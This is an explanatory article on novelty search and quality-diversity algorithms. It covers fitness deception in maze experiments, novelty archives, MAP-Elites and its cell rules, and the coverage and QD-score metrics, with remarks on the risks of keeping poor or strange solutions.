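# Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms, and the risk of rewarding behaviour nobody understands

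## Searching with an objective and searching for difference

Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms are methods of automated search, in which a computer program generates candidate solutions to a problem, tests them and uses the results to generate more. Most search methods favour the candidates that come closest to a stated goal. Novelty search, which dates from 2008, favours candidates that behave differently from those already tried. Quality-diversity algorithms, which followed from 2011, build a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Both grew out of evolutionary computation, a family of techniques loosely modelled on natural selection, and both depart from its usual practice.

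### The evolutionary loop

In *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook *Neuroevolution*, Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this usual practice with a robot that has to learn to fetch a ball. The algorithm begins with a population of random candidates, each a different way of controlling the robot. It runs every candidate and measures how close the robot came to the ball. It then picks the more successful candidates as parents and makes a new generation from them by mutation (small random changes) and recombination (mixing pieces of two parents). The new generation replaces some or all of the old one, and the process repeats until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

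A candidate's fitness, which later work also calls quality, is the number that measures how well it does the task. Mutation and recombination act on the candidate's genome, the encoded description from which the program builds the solution. The genome might encode, for instance, the connection strengths of a small neural network that steers the robot. An evolutionary algorithm needs only each candidate's fitness, not a formula for the right answer or a calculation of which way to adjust each connection. It can therefore be used on problems where nobody could write down the solution in advance, but its only information about the task is one number per candidate.

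### A dead end near the goal

A fitness landscape represents each possible genome as a place and its fitness as height. Selection moves the population uphill. A local optimum is the top of a hill that is not the highest one. Every small step from there leads down, so selection removes each mutation that might have been the first step toward a higher hill.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, built a maze with this trap. A simulated robot must reach a goal within a fixed time. A neural network drives it, using six sensors that measure the distance to nearby walls and four that indicate the direction of the goal. Fitness is a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when time is up. This measure would work well in an empty room, where every step towards the goal raises it. But the maze has a dead end that runs towards the goal and stops short of it, while the route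 that reaches the goal at first passes through places further away.

Suppose the constant is 300, the cul-de-sac ends 40 units from the goal, and the first bend of the open route is 180 units from the goal. A robot at the end of the cul-de-sac scores 260, while a robot that has reached the bend scores 120. Selection by fitness discards the second robot, even though it is the one worth building on.

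Researchers call it deception when following the fitness measure leads the search away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley use a deliberately loose definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable amount of time. An older definition, which David Goldberg gave in 1987, is narrower and concerns partial solutions that look good separately but do not combine into the best whole. The loose definition has a weakness, since the only sure way to find out that a problem is deceptive is to run the search and watch it fail. Specialists also disagree about how much deception matters. Lehman and Stanley cite some who think the field makes too much of it and one who concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging at all.

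The definition correctly places the fault in the fitness measure. If fitness in the maze were the distance still to travel along the open corridors, the cul-de-sac would score badly and the trap would disappear. But to compute that distance, the experimenter must already know the way through. This is easy in a maze, but for an ambitious goal usually nobody knows the way.

The robot at the bend is a stepping stone, a solution that has little value in itself but can lead to a valuable one. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap, a tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer has to push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

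A more striking case comes from Picbreeder, an online game in which players pick the images they find interesting and the program breeds new images from their choices. *Searching for / utilizing diversity*, another chapter of the *Neuroevolution* textbook, retells how players arrived at a picture of a skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent moon, a comet, a drop of water and a mask, and nobody had been aiming for a skull. When Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley later ran an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded similarity to the finished skull, it reproduced the general outline but missed most of the details. This is good evidence that resemblance to a goal can be a poor guide to reaching it. It is weaker evidence for rewarding difference alone, because the players chose images that interested them, which is a much more selective criterion.

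Older remedies for deception still select for fitness. One is to design a series of increasingly difficult tasks by hand. Experimenters have trained simulated two-legged walkers by first suspending them from a string, since a walker that falls over on every attempt gets no credit for moving its legs a little better. This approach takes detailed knowledge of the problem and a lot of supervision. Another remedy, fitness sharing, divides each candidate's fitness by a measure of how much it resembles the rest of the population, so candidates in crowded regions score lower. This slows the population's convergence on a single peak.

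Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, dropped fitness from selection and used novelty as a proxy for stepping stones. In a maze, the first robots drive into a wall and stop. Novelty search rewards a robot for driving into a different wall, whether or not that wall is nearer the goal. Once the population has used up the easy ways of hitting walls, a robot has to avoid them for a while to end up somewhere new, and eventually one of the new places is the goal. In the harder of the two mazes from 2011, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for selection by fitness. Novelty is still a proxy, and Lehman and Stanley concede that nobody can know which stepping stones are the right ones. Their method promotes anything that is genuinely different and leaves the rest to further search.

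### Why difference means difference in behaviour

A program needs a definition of "different" that it can apply. Comparing genomes is a bad choice for anything that acts, though the program already has the genomes and earlier diversity methods often compared them.

Many genomes produce the same behaviour. Risi and colleagues describe two networks with the same neurons and connections, listed in a different order. The networks behave identically, yet a comparison of their genomes can find no overlap. Ten interchangeable neurons can be listed in 3,628,800 orders. A search that rewarded genetic difference could keep collecting these reshuffled copies and never produce a robot that did anything new. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, call this problem genetic aliasing. A tiny genetic change can also transform behaviour. For example, flipping the sign of one neuron's output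 may turn a robot left where it used to turn right.

Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms therefore compare solutions by what they did. The experimenter chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers or labels that the program records when it tests a solution. In the maze, the descriptor is the robot's final coordinates. The set of all possible descriptor values is the behaviour space, and distance in that space stands for difference in behaviour. Two robots stuck in the same corner are close together in this space, even if their networks are very different.

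A descriptor can record something other than position. Risi and colleagues describe an experiment by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux in a room with seven lights, where a robot that drove onto a lit light switched on one or two others. The task was to switch on the last light, and every robot that failed had a fitness of zero. The fitness landscape was therefore flat rather than deceptive, and at the start selection could not favour one robot over another. The descriptor was the list of lights that were on, written as a string such as 1001000. Rewarding new strings gave credit for each additional light, and the search soon found the full sequence.

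Comparing behaviours instead of genomes also answers an early worry that a search rewarding novelty might never run out of new things to try. Although the number of possible networks is effectively unlimited, a robot can come to rest in only a limited number of places inside a walled maze, and all the networks that lead to the same spot count as a single behaviour. Lehman and Stanley point out that the task itself limits what can happen, even without a goal.

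The gain comes from discarding information, which also hides some differences between behaviours. A descriptor that records only the final position does not distinguish a robot that drove smoothly down the corridor from one that scraped along every wall to reach the same place. This is harmless and probably helpful for solving the maze, but someone who cared about damage to the robot would want a different descriptor. In choosing a descriptor, the experimenter judges which differences matter before the search has shown what the differences are.

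### Three reasons to reward difference

Researchers have rewarded difference for three distinct purposes, and each brings its own standard of success.

The original purpose of searching for difference was to reach a hard goal. Nearly all the robots that hit odd walls are useless, but that does not matter if one of their descendants gets through the maze. The search is judged by whether it reaches the goal and how many trials it takes.

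Pugh, Soros and Stanley object that this view overlooks the value of diversity itself. Quality-diversity search aims to produce a collection that is as diverse as possible, with each member performing as well as possible. An ordinary optimiser abandons parts of the behaviour space where performance is low, whereas a quality-diversity algorithm looks for the best solution in each part. One application collects many different ways of walking for a single robot, so that it has other gaits to use if it is damaged. Because the collection is the product, a useless member is a defect in it rather than just a by-product of the search. But the standard is relative, so the best solution in a poor region of the space can still be a poor one.

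A third group of researchers wants discovery to continue indefinitely. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, take natural evolution as the model and describe it as a single run of a single algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. Most evolutionary algorithms, by contrast, converge on a solution or get stuck, usually within days, and even those designed to diverge stop producing anything new fairly soon. Stanley and colleagues attribute this partly to selection for improvement, which discards the early stages of inventions. For example, selection for walking speed would eliminate a precursor of wings that did not help its owner walk faster.

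Success is hard to define in this case. Mark Bedau introduced a set of statistical measures in 1992, and Geb, a simulated world of competing creatures, passed the highest level of that test. Yet Stanley and colleagues admit that anyone watching such worlds saw creatures learn to chase each other and little else. They suspect that the notion of success is partly subjective. Bicycle gears, for example, are an innovation only where there are hills and people who want to climb them. So the hope of endless discovery depends on an observer who judges the new things worth having, and distance in behaviour space is no substitute for that judgement.

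The same algorithm can serve more than one of these purposes, which is one reason people arguing about whether novelty "works" often judge it by different standards. For example, a run that never solves the maze may still produce a good collection of driving styles.

### Present uses and the questions they raise

Researchers now use these methods well beyond mazes. In *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization*, Qin, Xiang and colleagues (2026) counted 716 publications on quality-diversity between 2015 and 2024, with applications in robotics, video games, engineering design, software testing and scheduling. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) applies the approach to robots handling objects, with a pass-or-fail check on whether each attempt completed the task.

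Program search is the newest large use. The candidates are programs, and a language model mutates them by rewriting their code. According to *GAE* (2026), OpenEvolve sorts programs into a grid by their features and keeps the best performer in each cell. AlphaEvolve, announced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), combines language models with automated evaluators and stores its programs in an evolutionary database. Google made it generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026).

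Two questions arise wherever people use these methods. The first is which solutions the algorithm stores, which it allows to become parents, and exactly what rule it uses to discard the rest. The second is whether the solutions it keeps are useful and safe. A fitness function has its faults, but it specifies what somebody wanted, whereas a reward for difference specifies no goal and favours whatever is least like the solutions people have already had a chance to examine. In a simulated maze the worst outcome is a robot in a strange corner, but a strange program or a strange movement of a real robot arm can do damage. Whether the search makes such damage more likely or reveals it earlier depends on the rules for keeping solutions.

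## How novelty search scores and stores new behaviour

Turning an ordinary evolutionary algorithm into novelty search only requires replacing its fitness score with a novelty score. Lehman and Stanley made this change to NEAT, an established method for evolving neural networks that begins with very small ones and adds neurons and connections over the generations. They left the rest of NEAT, including its mutation rates, as it was.

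### The score and the threshold

After each trial, the program compares the robot's behaviour descriptor with those of the current population and with those in the archive, a permanent list of past behaviours that were unusually novel when they first appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest of them:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and dist is the experimenter's chosen measure of difference. A high score means few robots have ended up nearby. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program adds the behaviour to the archive, where it will lower the scores of later robots that do something similar. The robots with the highest scores become parents. In the standard version, parents come only from the current population, not from the archive.

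Suppose behaviour is a single number, such as how far along a corridor the robot stopped, k is 2 and the threshold is 1. Earlier robots stopped at 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. A new robot stops at 1.2. Its two nearest neighbours are 0.2 and 0.3 away, so its score is the average, 0.25, which is below the threshold, and it is not added to the archive. Another robot stops at 5. Its two nearest neighbours are 3 and 3.5 away, so it scores 3.25 and is added.

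Usefulness does not affect this score. The robot at 5 would score 3.25 whether it had found the exit or fallen down a hole. If the exit were at 1.2, the robot that reached it would score 0.25 and probably leave no offspring. Lehman and Stanley do check every robot against the goal, but only to determine when the program should stop.

A place also loses its novelty as robots return to it. With 5 in the archive, a robot that stops at 5.1 has neighbours 0.1 and 3.1 away and still scores 1.6, which is enough to enter the archive. Once 5.1 is in the archive too, a robot that stops at 5.05 scores only 0.05. A larger k lets more robots visit a place before the score drops close to zero.

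In their 2008 experiments, Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and started the threshold at 3. The program lowered the threshold by 5 per cent if 2,500 robots went by without a new entry to the archive, and raised it by 20 per cent if more than four entered in that time. Every robot also had a 0.1 per cent chance of entering regardless of its score. A robot rejected when new behaviour was turning up quickly might therefore have been accepted when it was turning up slowly. Their 2011 paper gives a starting threshold of 6 and squares the distances, yet it reports identical maze results, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which description is right.

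The archive leaves out much of what the search tries. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018), which uses novelty search to map what different computing materials can do, describes the population as meandering around familiar behaviours until it produces something novel enough to exceed the archive's threshold. The framework therefore keeps a separate database of everything it has tried.

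The score is a rough estimate of how crowded a region is, and it can change abruptly. *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization* (2023) proves that replacing one stored behaviour can change a score by up to W/k, where W is the greatest distance between any two behaviours and k is the number of neighbours counted. In a maze 300 units across, with k at 15, the score could change by up to 20 units. If the behaviour space is unbounded, the change has no such limit. Counting more neighbours makes the score steadier, and the paper recommends a smoother estimate that uses every stored behaviour.

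### Two mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley first tested the method in two mazes with closed outer walls. They ran three versions of NEAT 40 times in each maze, allowing up to 250,000 evaluations (trials of a single robot) per run. One version selected robots by novelty, one by fitness, and the third, a control, by a random number assigned to each robot. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

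In the easier maze, novelty search and fitness-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness-based search needed 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, fitness-based search in 3, and random selection in 4.

Compared with random selection, fitness was a useful but slow guide in the easier maze, where it doubled the success rate, and no help in the harder one. The gap between novelty search (39) and random selection (4) shows that novelty search does more than ignore a misleading fitness signal, since random selection ignores it too. The averages hide a lot of variation. In the easier maze, the standard deviation for novelty search was 20,447 evaluations, larger than the mean.

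Novelty search also produced smaller networks. In the easier maze, they had about 25 connections, compared with 67 for fitness-based search. Lehman and Stanley suggest that deceptive landscapes keep fitness-based search from finding compact solutions. Part of the gap may instead come from run length, because NEAT keeps adding connections as it runs and the fitness runs lasted three times as long.

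Because mazes might particularly suit the method, Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder problem, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The robot's network controlled six joint movements, and its only two inputs were whether each foot was touching the ground. A fall ended the trial. The fitness version rewarded the square of the distance travelled. The novelty version recorded the robot's position once a second and rewarded any unfamiliar sequence of positions, so falling over in a new way could score as highly as walking.

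Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from fitness-based search. The best single gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8. Four fifths of the novelty runs produced a repeating stride. More than 40 per cent of the fitness runs settled on a robot that took fewer than four steps. This is a local optimum because lunging forward beats an early, clumsy attempt at walking. Novelty search was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04 for fitness-based search.

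The maze result does not depend on NEAT. According to Lehman and Stanley, Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced it in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, which started from random networks and had no mechanism for keeping genomes diverse. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. This makes sense because novelty search gives a robot almost no extra reward for stopping one unit from the goal instead of four.

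### The information behind each score

Lehman and Stanley call their comparison fair because both scores depend on where the robot ended up and every other setting is identical. Boldi and Spector (2023) dispute this kind of comparison in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained*. They argue that a single fitness value adds several aspects of performance together, which discards information that the diversity-seeking algorithm can use.

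In the maze, for example, a robot that stops 40 units east of the goal and one that stops 40 units west of it have the same fitness. Novelty search uses both coordinates, so it treats them as 80 units apart. The imbalance in information is larger for the walking robot, where fitness depends on one distance and the novelty score on up to 15 positions. Lehman and Stanley address this, arguing that a fitness function could use the intermediate positions only by favouring a particular style of walking, whereas novelty search can use them without specifying which style is good.

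That answers the charge of carelessness, but a better-informed objective might have done just as well. Boldi and Spector propose comparing novelty search with a multi-objective algorithm, which scores each aspect of performance separately. In the maze, these aspects might be the horizontal distance to the goal, the vertical distance, the length of the route and the number of turns. A robot level with the goal on one axis would then survive however far away it was on the other, and the population would stay varied without any reward for variety.

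Boldi and Spector proposed this comparison but did not run it. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) ran a related experiment. They divided a deceptive maze into regions and counted a robot's progress towards the goal in each region as a separate objective. To choose each parent, they used lexicase selection, which puts the objectives in random order, keeps only the robots that did best on the first, then the best of those on the next, and so on. Specialists can therefore become parents when the objectives they do well on come early in the order. The experiment compared this method with MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that divides behaviour space into cells and keeps the fittest solution in each.

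Lexicase selection found the best solution in the maze sooner than MAP-Elites. Boldi and colleagues also tried a chess puzzle in which a knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. Splitting the board into more regions improved lexicase selection's results, and with 16 or 64 objectives it beat MAP-Elites. This improvement supports the complaint that a single total score loses information.

The experiment by Boldi and colleagues is weaker evidence against diversity. They chose lexicase selection partly because it tends to keep a population diverse, so the experiment replaces one source of diversity with another. Dividing a maze into regions also gives the algorithm information about where each robot made its progress, which is close to what a descriptor does. The experiment used MAP-Elites to represent the whole family and did not test novelty search. When the task was to reach as many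 places as possible using little energy, the quality-diversity methods generally explored better.

The objection does limit what the original experiments prove. Novelty search succeeded where one sensible-looking fitness measure failed, but a richer set of objectives might also have succeeded. Lehman and Stanley would probably accept this, since they warn readers against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

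### What the archive is for

The usual explanation of the archive is that it stops the search from returning to behaviour it has already found. Without an archive, the program compares each robot only with the current population. Once the robots have filled the left side of the maze, the right side scores higher and the population moves there. The left side is then empty and counts as novel again, so the population can go back and forth forever. The archive prevents this cycle by keeping a permanent record of the left side.

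The archive adds computation because every new score requires searching it for the nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley tried limiting it to 250 entries, the size of the population, with each new entry overwriting the oldest. With this limit, novelty search solved the harder maze in all 40 runs. It took 38,324 evaluations on average, compared with 35,109 for the successful runs with an unlimited archive, and the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that discarding old entries did little harm because the population had changed too much to return to those behaviours. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the archive as optional.

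A small archive does cause problems in larger spaces. In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) simulated a four-legged robot in a big maze and described each route by 16 positions, or 32 numbers. They rescored populations from early in the search at later stages. If the archive works, an old population should score as less and less novel. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, the scores fell at first and then rose again, as the program discarded the entries that had made those behaviours count as familiar. Larger archives reduced the problem. Every version still found a solution within the first hundred generations, although the robots also earned a reward for reaching three target areas, and Salehi and colleagues ran each version only three times.

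Their alternative does not use an archive. One neural network, with fixed random weights, turns each descriptor into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to reproduce these lists for behaviours the search has already found. It makes large errors on unfamiliar descriptors, and the size of the error is the novelty score. In the ordinary deceptive maze, this method covered the whole space, a little more slowly than the archive did. In the larger maze, it computed scores in about a quarter of the time that an archive of 6,000 entries needed. However, nobody can tell which past behaviours made a new one count as familiar, whereas an archive lets researchers list its neighbours.

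Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), from the same group, later questioned the usual explanation in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*. They argue that returning to regions already explored is often desirable, and that a good archive causes the search to do so. Some regions may be reachable only through a rare mutation from a particular place, so the search has to revisit that place many times before the mutation occurs.

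They demonstrate this with a toy problem where all possible behaviours lie along a spiral on a flat surface. Two things push the search outwards. The score uses straight-line distance, which cuts across the turns of the spiral and makes the inner part look crowded even where it is unexplored. A mutation of a given size also moves a candidate further along the spiral on the outer turns than on the inner ones. Without an archive, the population ended up trapped near the outer edge. It covered the whole spiral only when the researchers both measured distance along the curve and adjusted mutations to move candidates equally far anywhere on it. Neither correction is practical on a real robot.

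An unlimited archive solved the problem without any such correction. The population moved outwards until the outer turns filled up, then swung back towards the centre, then out again in smaller and smaller swings. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries failed because they dropped their entries for the outer turns before the population had got all the way back. The search needed more than 1,000 entries to succeed reliably, even though the population was only 30.

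The apparent contradiction with the maze run, which used 250 entries, comes from a difference in tasks. Lehman and Stanley needed one robot to reach one place, while Salehi and colleagues wanted the search to cover everything. An archive that drops old entries is probably good enough for solving a single problem, but it can't support a claim that the search has looked everywhere. Even a large archive supports that claim only for differences that the descriptor records.

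### What novelty search converges to

If the search keeps moving away from crowded regions, it should end up spread evenly. In *Novelty search* (2019), Stephane Doncieux, Alban Laflaquière and Alexandre Coninx formally assert that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random search in behaviour space, trying every achievable behaviour about equally often. They support this with a model, which they checked against a classic novelty search experiment.

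Novelty search ends up equivalent to random search over behaviours, which is useful because a program cannot sample behaviours directly. It can only pick or alter genomes, and random genomes produce a very uneven mix of behaviours. In the maze, random search over genomes keeps producing runs that hit the nearest walls, while novelty search gradually approaches an even spread over final positions, including those that hardly any genome produces.

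Even sampling also implies that novelty search should fail when the goal takes up too little of the achievable space. If the goal takes up 1 per cent of the space, an even search hits it about once in 100 trials. If the space becomes a hundred times larger and the goal stays the same size, the search needs about 10,000 trials. This fits the finding that novelty search lost its clear advantage once Lehman and Stanley had removed two outer walls of the harder maze. However, the theory describes the long run, and most successful runs stop well before that. In a shorter run the order of discovery matters, and Lehman and Stanley argue that NEAT helps by trying small networks and simple behaviours first.

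Once a bounded space is full, it is less obvious what the search still rewards. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, using a mathematical toy problem, the harder maze and a robot arm pushing a ball. They focused on evolvability, which they define as how much of the behaviour space an individual's mutated offspring can reach and how evenly the offspring cover it. In the maze and arm experiments, they generated 5,000 extra offspring for each individual and used them only for this measurement.

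Evolvability rose under novelty search and stayed high throughout the 1,000 generations, long after the population had reached the edges of the behaviour space. This held whether the program archived the most novel offspring or a random sample, which suggests that the exact entry rule matters less than one might expect. Doncieux and colleagues attribute the result to constantly shifting novelty scores. Past behaviours are never spread perfectly evenly, so some region is always slightly emptier, and the families that reach it first are those whose offspring land far from their parents.

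The algorithm therefore favours genomes in which a small change produces a large change in behaviour, even though nobody specified that preference. This helps with exploration and with adapting to a new task. But an engineer who wanted to adjust a finished controller slightly, and to know roughly what it would do afterwards, would want small changes to have small effects.

### Novelty and surprise

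A novel thing is usually surprising, but either quality can occur without the other. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which a player turns over cards and guesses the next one. If every card so far has been different, another new card is novel but not surprising, because the player expects new cards. A repeated card would surprise the player even though it isn't novel.

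Surprise search rewards behaviour that departs from a prediction. It extrapolates from how behaviour has shifted over at least the two previous generations to predict where the current generation should be, then scores each individual by its distance from that prediction. Suppose that robots in one generation stopped at around 2 and those in the next at around 4. The prediction for the following generation is 6. A robot that stops at 6 has reached a new position but earns no reward for surprise. One that stops at 2 earns a large reward, although many robots have stopped there before. Surprise search can therefore lead back to old behaviour, which novelty search normally discourages.

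Gravina and colleagues compared surprise search with novelty search in four mazes that they designed and 60 that a program generated. Both methods did better than selection by fitness. Surprise search was as efficient as novelty search in the designed mazes, and in the generated ones it solved the task more often and, on average, faster. This is some further evidence that backtracking can help, though it all comes from maze navigation and from the researchers who invented surprise search.

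In curiosity search, the program compares an individual's behaviour with the areas that individual has already explored during its lifetime (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019, *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity*). A robot can therefore earn a reward for entering a room that is new to it, even if thousands of earlier robots have visited that room.

None of these scores measures what a person would find new or unexpected. Surprise search extrapolates from a few recent generations, so a high score means only that an individual's behaviour differs from what that trend predicted. An engineer might find a high-scoring robot's behaviour ordinary, and might be surprised by another robot that did what the program had predicted.

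## How quality-diversity algorithms decide what to keep

Novelty search ignores how well a solution does its task. Quality-diversity algorithms do consider this, as fitness, but they use it mainly to compare solutions that behave alike. A slow, heavy walker has to beat other slow, heavy walkers to be kept, but it doesn't have to beat a light, fast one. The algorithms differ in how they decide which solutions are alike enough to compete, so two of them can keep different solutions after trying the same candidates.

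Suppose a search produces five candidates, in the order a to e, and the behaviour descriptor is a single number. The last four columns show which candidates each of four rules keeps.

| Candidate | Descriptor | Fitness | Novelty archive | MAP-Elites | Minimum distance with replacement | Dominated Novelty Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 5 | kept | – | – | – |
| b | 0.6 | 8 | – | kept | kept | kept |
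| c | 2.5 | 1 | kept | – | – | – |
| d | 7.0 | 9 | kept | no cell | kept | kept |
| e | 2.9 | 3 | – | kept | kept | kept |

The novelty archive in this example uses k = 1 and a threshold of 1 and, for simplicity, compares each candidate only with stored solutions. Candidate a enters because the archive is empty. Candidate b is 0.4 from a, so the program rejects it. Candidates c and d are 2.3 and 4.5 from their nearest stored neighbours, so both enter. Candidate e is 0.4 from c, so the program rejects it too. The archive now holds c, the worst of the five, but lacks b, the second best. As Cully and Demiris point out in *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017), such an archive keeps only the first solution of each type, so its quality cannot improve over time.

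### Local competition

*Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) introduced the first algorithm to combine novelty with a local use of fitness. It evolved simulated creatures whose bodies changed along with their controllers. Rewarding only unusual bodies would not have worked, because almost no arbitrary body can move. Rewarding speed across the whole population let the body that was easiest to make fast take over, so each run ended with one kind of creature. An ant-like body, for example, will never travel as fast as a cheetah-like one, however well its controller works.

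Novelty search with local competition gives each creature two scores: a novelty score and a local competition score, which is the share of its nearest neighbours in behaviour space that have lower fitness. The program combines the two by Pareto ranking, in which one creature dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Creatures that no other creature dominates rank first. The program then sets them aside and repeats the comparison to find the next rank.

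With two neighbours per candidate, d comes first in the example because it has the highest novelty score and beats both its neighbours. Candidates a, b and e tie for second, and c is last. Candidate e ties with b despite having less than half b's fitness, because e is slightly more isolated and beats one of its two neighbours.

Lehman and Stanley report that the fittest creatures from local competition were less fit than those from global competition, because local competition spreads a population of fixed size over many body types. They think a wide variety of well-adapted creatures is more interesting than one champion, but admit that this is a matter of taste.

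Fitness affects which creatures reproduce in this algorithm but not which ones enter the novelty archive, so the algorithm's output is its final population. A candidate's nearest neighbours can also be far away. Candidate d's neighbours are at distances of 4.1 and 4.5, so it competes "locally" against solutions that behave quite differently. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that this is most likely early in a run, when few solutions exist. They also object that the local scores then compete across the whole population. The search focuses less on a creature that narrowly beats its neighbours than on one elsewhere that beats its own by more, and as regions fill up it becomes hard to predict where the search will go next.

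### MAP-Elites and the empty-cell rule

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune proposed as a simpler alternative, divides the behaviour space into cells before the search begins. The program generates a batch of random solutions, tests them and puts each in the cell that matches its descriptor. It then repeats the same steps until time runs out:

1. Pick a filled cell at random, with every filled cell equally likely.
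2. Copy its occupant with a random change.
3. Test the copy and record its fitness and descriptor.
4. Find the cell for that descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the copy. If it is occupied, store the copy only if it is fitter than the occupant, and discard the occupant.

The occupant of a cell is called its elite. The elites serve as the parents, the record of past behaviour and the final product, so there is no separate population. The program also looks up a single cell instead of searching for nearest neighbours.

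In the example, the behaviour space runs from 0 to 6 in cells one unit wide. Candidate a goes into the first cell, and b replaces it. Candidate c goes into the third cell with a fitness of 1, and e replaces it. The program has no cell for d, the fittest of the five, because the experimenter did not expect a descriptor of 7. Mashak, Schrum and Alexander (2026), in *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties*, instead assign out-of-range values to the nearest cell. That would keep d but record it as a behaviour between 5 and 6.

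An empty cell accepts any solution, whatever its fitness. Candidate c would have entered even with a fitness of minus 100, and if e had never appeared, c would still be there at the end. An "elite" is therefore only the best solution found so far in its cell, and it may be the only one found there. The rule sets no minimum fitness, which matters for safety when a bad solution can do harm. If fitness measurements are noisy, a solution that got a lucky score can also occupy a cell for a long time.

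Quality-diversity algorithms accept poor solutions to preserve stepping stones to better ones. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some elites, they found that most had a parent from nearby in the map. But their longer lineages often passed through many different regions, so a poor solution in one cell could be an ancestor of a good one in another.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to report whether a pattern was present on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The map had 512 by 512 cells, and its axes were the networks' connection cost and modularity. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling on all four measures (p < 10⁻⁷). It found better single networks than the ordinary algorithm, which selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune could not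 explain why random sampling filled more cells than novelty search with local competition did. They released the paper as a preliminary draft and said they would redo the experiments.

MAP-Elites does not always outperform local competition. *Quality Diversity* compares the two in a maze where the aim is to collect different driving styles. Local competition was among the best methods there, and MAP-Elites was less consistent from run to run.

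Cell size determines which solutions compete with each other. Mashak and colleagues searched for molecules with useful optical properties and sorted them by number of atoms and bonds into grids of 100 or 400 cells. Ordinary MAP-Elites, which tried to maximise one property, produced better trade-offs across all four properties with 100 cells. A variant that keeps every molecule that no other in its cell beats on all counts, and so can store several per cell, did better with 400. These results don't support a general rule for cell size, and each run tested only about 2,000 molecules.

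A grid quickly becomes unmanageable as dimensions are added. Ten divisions per dimension give 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. A common remedy is to fix the number of cells in advance, spread their centres evenly, and assign each solution to the nearest centre. With more dimensions, however, each cell covers a much larger range of behaviour, so a small mutation is less likely to reach a new one.

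Keeping only the fittest solution in each cell can also leave the search stuck on local optima. *Quality Diversity* tests a variant with a second slot in each cell, where a less fit newcomer has a 30 per cent chance of being stored. When the descriptor was the robot's final position, this variant got significantly further than standard MAP-Elites through both of the harder mazes. Cully and Demiris describe a more drastic intervention in which Joel Lehman and colleagues deleted all but 10 solutions every 100,000 generations. In some set-ups, this raised the number of filled cells by 20 per cent and average quality by 50 per cent.

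### Coverage and QD-score

Researchers usually judge these collections by two numbers. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Coverage is the fraction of cells that contain a solution. QD-score is the sum of the elites' fitness values:

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

Here t is the number of cells, Qᵢ is the fitness of the elite in cell i, and an empty cell counts as zero. In the example, MAP-Elites fills two of six cells, so its coverage is 33 per cent. Its QD-score is 8 + 3 = 11. If the program had put d in the nearest cell, coverage would be 50 per cent and the QD-score would be 20.

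Full coverage may be impossible. For example, many cells in Mashak and colleagues' grids must stay empty because a molecule cannot have just any combination of atoms and bonds. To allow for such limits, Mouret and Clune count only the cells that could be filled, in practice those that at least one run of some algorithm has filled.

A search can raise both coverage and the QD-score by filling empty cells with low-fitness solutions. Suppose a map has 100 cells, and 10 of them hold solutions with a fitness of 90 out of 100. Coverage is 10 per cent and the QD-score is 900. If the search then fills another 40 cells with solutions of fitness 10, coverage rises to 50 per cent and the QD-score to 1,300, while the average fitness of the collection drops from 90 to 26. None of the original solutions got worse, so someone who wants a complete map would call this progress, but someone who picks a solution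 at random is now more likely to get a poor one.

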